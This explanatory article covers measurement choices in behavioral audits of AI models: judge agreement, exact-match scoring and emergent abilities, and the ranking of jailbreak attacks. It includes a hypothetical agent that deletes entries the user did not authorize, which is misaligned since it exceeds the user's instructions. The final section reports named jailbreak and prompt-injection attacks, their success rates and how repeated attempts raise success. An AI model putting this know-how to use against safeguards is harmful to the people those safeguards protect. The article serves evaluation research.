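# How the Choice of Summary Statistic Shapes Conclusions in Behavioral Audits of Generative Models

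## How an audit turns transcripts into a single number

In a behavioral audit of a generative model, the auditor sends the model requests, or gives it tasks and tools, and keeps a full record of what it wrote and did in each run, called a transcript. A large audit produces too many transcripts to weigh one by one, so the auditor reduces them to a summary statistic, such as the share of requests the model refused or the share of tasks it completed. There is usually more than one defensible way to do this, and the choice can change the conclusion.

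In 2024, in the first joint testing exercise of their international network, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same set of grade-school mathematics word problems, GSM8K. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three had the model reason step by step after eight worked examples, and two of them used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning (output parsing) and how long they let the reasoning run (token limits). After they dealt with both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the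 United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

The model was the same throughout. The American and British teams gave margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, so a reader of the first results would have taken Singapore's shortfall for a real difference. Of the two causes, the token limit changes the transcript itself, since a reply that stops early may never reach its answer, while parsing changes only how the evaluator reads a finished transcript. The institutes did not report how many points each cause accounted for. On a second test, of reading comprehension, they deliberately wrote different prompts and got scores from 73.3 to 82.7. Because the model had answered under different instructions, there was no reason to expect identical scores.

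*Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" more broadly, to mean third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. A behavioral audit can be done with much less access. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with implanted hidden behaviors, the automated auditor's default tool sends the model a message and returns the reply.

### From one transcript to one figure

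In a hypothetical audit, an auditor wants to know how often AI agents, models that operate software on someone's behalf, do things their users have not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from a mailing list and to check before changing anything else. The agent deletes 14 duplicates. It notices three addresses that no longer work, reasons that the user will probably want them gone, deletes them too, and reports all 17 deletions at the end. The transcript contains the instruction, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and the closing message.

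The auditor sampled 200 transcripts per model, including that one, by writing 40 tasks and running each five times under one set of instructions and settings. This sample already excludes whatever the model would have done on other tasks or with other tools.

A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, then labels the transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists five forms the score can take. The mailing-list run might get a "yes" for unauthorized action, a "partial" on a scale of none, partial and critical, a count of three, a 1 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, or a "worse" when compared with a run where the agent stopped to ask. The "yes" doesn't record that the addresses were dead or that the agent admitted deleting them, so an agent that wiped the whole list and hid it would get the same "yes". In *Log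 analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize agent benchmarks in general because a pass/fail score discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning that produced the outcome.

An audit also has to settle how finely to label transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals explained why agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. They first searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" and found a few refusals, but when they read further, they found clear refusals with none of the keywords. They then used a language-model judge with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. A yes/no label would have grouped an agent that refused at first and then did the work with one that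 never started.

Auditors often check a judge by having a second one label the same transcripts. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them when the behavior is rare, because two judges who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each judge says "yes", then

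κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 transcripts, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flags, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, well below the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa measures only agreement, so two judges who make the same mistakes can still have a kappa of 1.

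Next the auditor combines the five runs of each task. Suppose the agent deleted the dead addresses in one of the five runs. The average gives this task a score of 0.2, a majority vote gives it 0, and the any-of-five rule, which checks for at least one occurrence, gives it 1. Software often makes this choice by default. Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation framework, averages the runs of each task before combining tasks, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. Under the defaults in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer and a missing one, including a detected refusal, both count as zero, and averaging removes the label that distinguished them. An evaluator can also have Inspect compute both the mean and any-of-five success from the same runs and designate one as the headline result, as an example in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* does.

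Auditors who combine tasks into one score have to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. A single average also doesn't show whether failures are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

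This last loss matters most when the auditor compares models. Suppose model A, the one with the mailing list, oversteps in one run out of five on 20 of the 40 tasks and never on the others. Model B oversteps in every run on 6 tasks and never on the others.

| Summary statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs with an unauthorized action | 10% | 15% |
| Share of tasks with one in at least one of five runs | 50% | 15% |
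| Share of tasks with one in most of the five runs | 0% | 15% |

Model A looks better on the first and third lines and much worse on the second, and all three are correct. Someone who will use the agent once per job cares about the first line, while someone who will run the same job every week has reason to look at the second. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing the statistic to fit the purpose, for instance average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. This guidance comes from the same network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

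### Estimate and estimand

The 10% for model A is an estimate. The estimand is the quantity the auditor wants to know, perhaps the share of ordinary office jobs in which model A would overstep. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Saying that 65% is more than 40% describes the patients in the trial. Saying that future patients will do better is an inference, and calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure (side effects and cost might matter too). If the researchers had compared two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova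 and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates on AI models regularly go wrong in this way.

The same number can also be used to estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

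An estimate can miss its estimand because of random error or because the procedure measures the wrong thing, and more data reduces only the random error. Suppose model A oversteps in 10% of jobs, but the judge misses 30% of those cases, so the measured share settles around 7%. With 200 transcripts from separate tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval around 7% runs from about 3.5% to 10.5%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000 transcripts, the interval narrows to between 6.6% and 7.4% and no longer includes the true rate.

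*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulations in which ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. The intervals left out the variation from the choice of judge and prompt, which does not shrink with more items. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using several judges reduces the variance from the choice of judge, but it does not establish that the judges are right on average. Messing treats that as a separate question that needs outside evidence such as human labels.

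### Five kinds of conclusion

People use audit figures to support claims about a level, a ranking, a trend, the effect of a change, or the existence of a behavior. Such a claim survives a change of statistic if another reasonable way of summarizing the same transcripts still supports it, and which features of the result must stay the same depends on the claim.

The reported level is the conclusion most sensitive to the choice of statistic. "10% of runs" and "50% of tasks" are both true of model A, so levels can be expected to match only between statistics that estimate the same quantity. A verdict on whether a model stays within a limit may hold across more statistics, but in this example, with a limit of 20%, model A passes on runs and fails on tasks.

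A ranking depends only on the order of the models, and Kendall's tau measures how closely two statistics agree on that order. It is the number of pairs of models that both statistics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one statistic orders four models A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, ranked chatbots twice from the same data, once naively and once with corrections for the judge's preferences, such as those for longer answers and for models from its own developer. Tau between the two rankings was 0.80, which means that about one pair in ten changed order, assuming no ties.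 Tau weights all pairs equally, although a swap at the top of a table usually matters more to readers than one at the bottom.

Some changes of statistic cannot change how models rank. For example, converting every model's final rate into odds preserves the order, because a higher rate always means higher odds. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, prove similarly that accuracy stays the same if a revision only renames the categories in both the answer key and the predictions. Substantive revisions to the key can change the results. Their main data come from programs that extract relations between people, places and things from documents, which is quite different from auditing a chatbot, but they froze the programs' outputs and changed only the key, so any change in scores came from the key. They compared two methods by the gap between each one's scores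 on relations within a sentence and relations across sentences. Under the original key, one method's gap was 0.031 larger than the other's. Under the corrected key, the difference was −0.005, with an interval that included zero. The order nominally reversed, but it is safer to conclude that a clear difference became a tie.

Reporting failure rates instead of success rates can change the shape of a trend but not its direction. Success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% over three releases seem to level off, which could suggest that progress has stalled. The equivalent failure rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, falling tenfold from each release to the next.

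When an audit measures the effect of a change, such as a new safeguard or a new way of deploying a model, its summary number has to get the direction of the effect right, and often the rough size too. An average across models can get both wrong for individual models. The forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in six models. Each of three software setups around the models raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Under the setup that split each task into pieces for separate calls, Claude Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The small average gain therefore gives the wrong direction for Claude Opus and greatly understates the improvement for Llama 4.

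An auditor can show that a behavior exists without estimating its rate. Kirgis and colleagues note that for a rare and serious act, such as an agent deleting a database, a few confirmed incidents may be enough; false alarms are easy to weed out by reading, so auditors should focus on not missing cases. Reducing the transcripts to a single number can still hide the behavior. A majority vote gives model A a score of 0% although 20 of its transcripts contain an unauthorized action, and only someone who kept the transcripts could find them. Showing that a behavior is absent is much harder. An auditor who finds no case in 200 independent transcripts, with a judge that misses nothing, can rule out only a true rate above about 1.5%, or one job in 67, at the usual 95% confidence.

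## Exact-match scoring and the apparent jumps in ability of larger models

As language models grow, they get smoothly better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but their scores on particular tests have looked much less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. If dangerous abilities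 arrive in the same way, an auditor learns little about the next model by testing the current one.

Wei and colleagues already warned that exact-match scoring, which gives an answer 1 if it matches the reference answer in every token and 0 otherwise, could disguise steady gains as a jump. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tests, where the answer is a single choice. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule explains much more than Wei and colleagues had thought.

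### From token accuracy to exact match

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. An answer of *L* tokens then matches exactly with probability *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For answers of 20 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that match exactly |
|---|---|---|
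| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. The slope of *p*^*L* is *L* × *p*^(*L*−1). Near *p* = 0.80, one more point of token accuracy therefore adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match rate, while near 0.99 it adds more than 16. Longer answers make the curve flatter at the start and steeper at the end.

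Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, −log *p*, falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, so that loss = (*N*/*c*)^α with α < 0. Developers have seen this pattern in many model families. The exact-match rate is then exp(−*L* × loss). This formula has no threshold in *N*, but its curve looks much like the published jumps when model size is plotted on the usual logarithmic axis. The expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), shows no such jump.

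A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* = 0.70 gets a 20-token answer right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero, and a reader cannot tell from that score whether the model has learned anything.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false. If a model with *p* = 0.90 made all its mistakes in one answer out of ten, 90% of its answers would match exactly, whereas the formula gives 12%. Exact match therefore bends the curve only to the extent that errors are spread over many answers.

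### Rescoring, surveying and manufacturing jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this account on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the reference, performance improved smoothly. Only the scoring rule can account for this difference. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies. However, four models are few for judging how smooth a curve is, especially with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest.

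Most other models with reported jumps were closed to outsiders, so for their second test Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They looked for curves whose total rise was large compared with their typical step, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a list of jumps that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

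The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, although many tasks are scored with several. In a more direct follow-up test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

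In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. Other networks improved steadily at classifying single handwritten characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

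The reconstruction score is a threshold rate, the share of outputs whose graded score reaches a cutoff. It can make a steady trend look curved even though no probabilities are multiplied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the general case as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a model's grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the pass mark is 5. As the average grade rises from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 6, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The average rises by one point each time, but the pass rate rises by 2 percentage points at the first step and 34 at each of the last two.

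### When only the exact answer is useful

*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's blog post replying to the critics, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add. For this user, the exact-match rate is the estimand. A model that goes from almost never right to usually right has become useful, even if its token accuracy rose gradually.

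The same holds for agents that carry out long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to *s*. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent never recovers from an error, this length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For *s* = 50%, it is about 7 steps at 90% step accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would show up as less than one point on a benchmark of short tasks.

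Their experiment also shows how inaccurate the formula can be. Sinha and colleagues gave seven open models a list of words with numbers attached and had them look up one word per turn and keep a running total. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas with a constant 99% accuracy per step it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per step declined as the runs went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. An auditor who measures accuracy on single steps and multiplies can therefore badly overestimate how reliable an agent is over a long run.

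Wei granted that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict when exact match would start to rise sharply, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. There has been some progress since. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a large 2025 experiment in which scores based on the likelihood of answers made five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. Auditors watching for a dangerous ability therefore have reason to record the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model gave it, because the probability may start to change while the exact-match rate is still zero.

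### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some jumps persist even when the score is continuous, which is the harder objection to the mirage account. Wei's post includes an example in which the loss curve itself bends sharply on a test of transcribing the phonetic alphabet.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them at intervals during training on 12 datasets, and plotted the results against pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) instead of model size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), C-Eval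 (a similar exam in Chinese), and grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

Du and colleagues also dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' interpretation of the Brier score, where lower is better. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore reflects guesses spread more evenly across the options, and only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability. In Du and colleagues' reading of the rescored BIG-Bench tasks, only the largest model beat that threshold, but this reading depends on a guess about how the scores were normalized.

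Du and colleagues make a good case that switching to a continuous score does not always remove the turning point. Their case for a sudden change inside the model is weaker, because a continuous score can still be a curved function of something smoother. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science exam, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Once they divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options, this was true of only 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the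 relationship further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

Predicting accuracy requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one. For example, if a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% but raises a wrong one from 1% to 6%, it now gets the question wrong. This finding qualifies the 2023 paper, which shares three authors with the paper reporting it, by showing that a continuous score can still be hard to predict.

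More recent work has found some sudden changes beneath the benchmark score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers than they were trained on and those that had not. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss. The average over all runs rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common result jumped. Charts usually include only one run per size, so they can show either pattern depending on which runs the developer happened to get.

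Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied single-token answers, for which *p*^*L* is just *p*. They followed Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starting points per size. On a task such as continuing a repeated series of digits, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain. No choice of metric explains that result, although it concerns individual prompts and small models.

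A smooth average can also hide such jumps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The overall loss fell smoothly because the models learned different tokens at different times. So the steady rise in *p* that the exact-match argument assumes may itself be an average over many small jumps.

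The dispute has narrowed as a result. The scoring rule explains the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic well, and the 2023 paper never claimed that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Some abrupt changes do happen inside models. It is still unclear how many of the jumps reported in 2022 reflect such changes, because the clearest evidence comes from small models or from following one model through training, whereas the original claim was based on comparing finished models of different sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone claiming a jump first try a continuous score, separate easy from hard questions, vary the prompts, and look for internal changes that precede the visible one.

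### What the change of scale preserves

Going from token accuracy to exact match, like converting rates into odds, keeps models in the same order if the answers have a fixed length and the test is large enough to separate the low scores. In the 2024 study of multiple-choice scores, for example, turning log-probabilities into probabilities left every rank correlation with compute unchanged, because that step is an increasing transformation of a single quantity. The next step took the wrong options into account, so the order was no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Rescaling graded scores before averaging them can also change the order.

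Two metrics that rank models in the same order can still rank their improvements differently. Suppose new training raises one model's token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 and another's from 0.95 to 0.99. The first model gains more in token accuracy (10 points versus 4), but the second gains more in exact match on 20-token answers (46 points versus 11). An auditor who reports which model the training helped more therefore has to specify the metric.

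## Eight jailbreak attacks ranked under three definitions of success

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack obtained a forbidden answer. They use the same rate to compare how well models resist attack. The rate depends on what the judge accepts as a forbidden answer and on how many tries the attack gets at each request.

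In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that gives each response a risk score. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, that grades responses by the criteria of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. For the classifier and the language model, a score above 0.5 counts as success.

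The table gives each attack's success rate over all 150 combinations of request and model. The names of the attacks are only labels here.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
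| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource-language attack ranks first under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT criteria. Much of the remaining order changes too, since Kendall's tau between the first and last columns is −0.46 with that attack and −0.29 without it. The first two columns agree better, with a tau of 0.64. No judge is always the strictest. The classifier counts no successes for DeepInception, while the StrongREJECT judge counts 56 out of 150. An auditor choosing the two strongest attacks for a safety test would pick low-resource languages and PAIR under keyword matching or the classifier, but PAP and DeepInception under StrongREJECT.

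Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest model to break under all three judges, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. The experiment cannot show why the models fell in this order, because they differ in design, training and generation settings.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and they ran the full experiment only once. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% on one model has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the ranking of attacks with similar scores, such as DeepInception and AutoDAN in the last column, is unreliable. A fall from 96.0% to 2.7%, however, is too large to be due to chance.

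### Responses that neither refuse nor help

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that Vicuna gave under the low-resource-language attack. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the prompt as a translation task. For example, one request asked for a letter to someone's employer making false accusations, and Vicuna returned a garbled English version of that request. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The attack also produced a response in each of four languages, and keyword matching counted the attack as a success if any one of them contained no refusal phrase.

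Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already run into this problem. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce it, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with its own scoring method, to measure how much useful information an attacker would actually get. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

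score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings, given from 1 to 5, are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In terms of the original ratings *s* and *c*, a response that is not a refusal scores (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which passes the 0.5 cutoff. Ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5, which does not. The instructions also tell the judge to treat a response with no specific helpful information as a refusal, so a request translated back into English should score 0.

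The cutoff made little difference in this case. Nguyen and colleagues also report the average score for each attack and model, and it never differs from the success rate by more than about five points. The judge evidently gave most responses a score close to 0 or 1.

Souly and colleagues tested which automatic judges come closest to human opinion. They paid five people to rate 1,361 responses obtained with 17 attacks, and took the median rating of each response. They then ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by the human ratings and by each automatic judge, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Keyword matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank attacks higher when people ranked them lower. StrongREJECT had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.90 with a small model trained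 to imitate that judge's scores.

Souly and colleagues found that the attacks that best suppress refusals also tend to make the answers worse, which can make the correlation negative even though a model has to stop refusing before it can help. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Since Dolphin was willing to answer anyway, any change in its scores had to come from its ability to answer well. The attacks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. The same pattern appeared when they applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore credits an attack for reducing them and misses the decline in answer quality.

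This evidence supports the last column of the table over the first, but with reservations. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's judgments against human labels, and the results for GPT-4o-mini may not carry over to it. Two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR, also used Qwen3-30B to construct their prompts or guide their search, and PAP came first under that judge. Nguyen and colleagues also say that their code for rescaling the scores and selecting responses still needs checking.

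The 96.0% from keyword matching is a good estimate of how often a model departs from its usual refusal wording, but a poor estimate of how often an attacker gets help.

### One attempt or many

The number of tries varied among the eight attacks. DeepInception and ICA produced one response per request, PAIR up to nine, and rewriting up to 25, although the judges considered only some of these. A one-shot success rate is the share of requests for which a single response succeeds, and an any-of-*K* success rate is the share for which at least one of *K* responses succeeds.

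To see how the two are related, suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. At 90 attempts the attack reaches most of its goals, though 99% of its attempts fail. The share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals reached are different estimands, like the shares of runs and of tasks for the mailing-list agent. The share of goals reached matters most against an attacker who can automate thousands of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but most papers report the share of goals reached.

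An auditor cannot calculate the success rate over many attempts by putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula, because requests differ in difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) in one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and over 99% at 100. The measured rates are lower because some cases have a much lower chance than the average, and extra attempts help little with those.

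Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *K* attempts falls roughly as *K*^(−α) when *K* is large. The smaller α is, the more requests have a chance close to zero, and the more slowly the success rate climbs. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share that have not yet succeeded. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, and were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true chance gave an average error of 12 points, because a request that fails 100 times in a row gets an estimated chance of zero.

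The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested two on GPT-4.1-mini with the same requests and the same judge. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts the rates were 92.6% for text augmentation and 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A claim that one of these attacks is stronger therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

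Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal on Vicuna, but its cause is less clear. In the main experiment, rewriting beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% under the StrongREJECT criteria. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to a single search with at most five responses. With these changes, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Rewriting now had both fewer responses and fewer starting points, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed. If all requests had been equally difficult, going from one attempt to five would have raised DeepInception's rate from 32% to about 85%, so the observed 66% again suggests that some requests are much harder than others.

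### The best of 392 responses against a single one

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalyzed a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 13B scored 0.89 and an established rival scored 0.31. For the first attack, the original researchers had sampled eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the rival, they had generated one response per request. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share that succeeded on a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The rival's search goes through 500 candidate prompts, so the researchers could have given it 392 attempts too.

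Some generation settings could still make a model easier to break, as the published comparison claimed. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 100 requests again and sampled 49 responses to each under every setting. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

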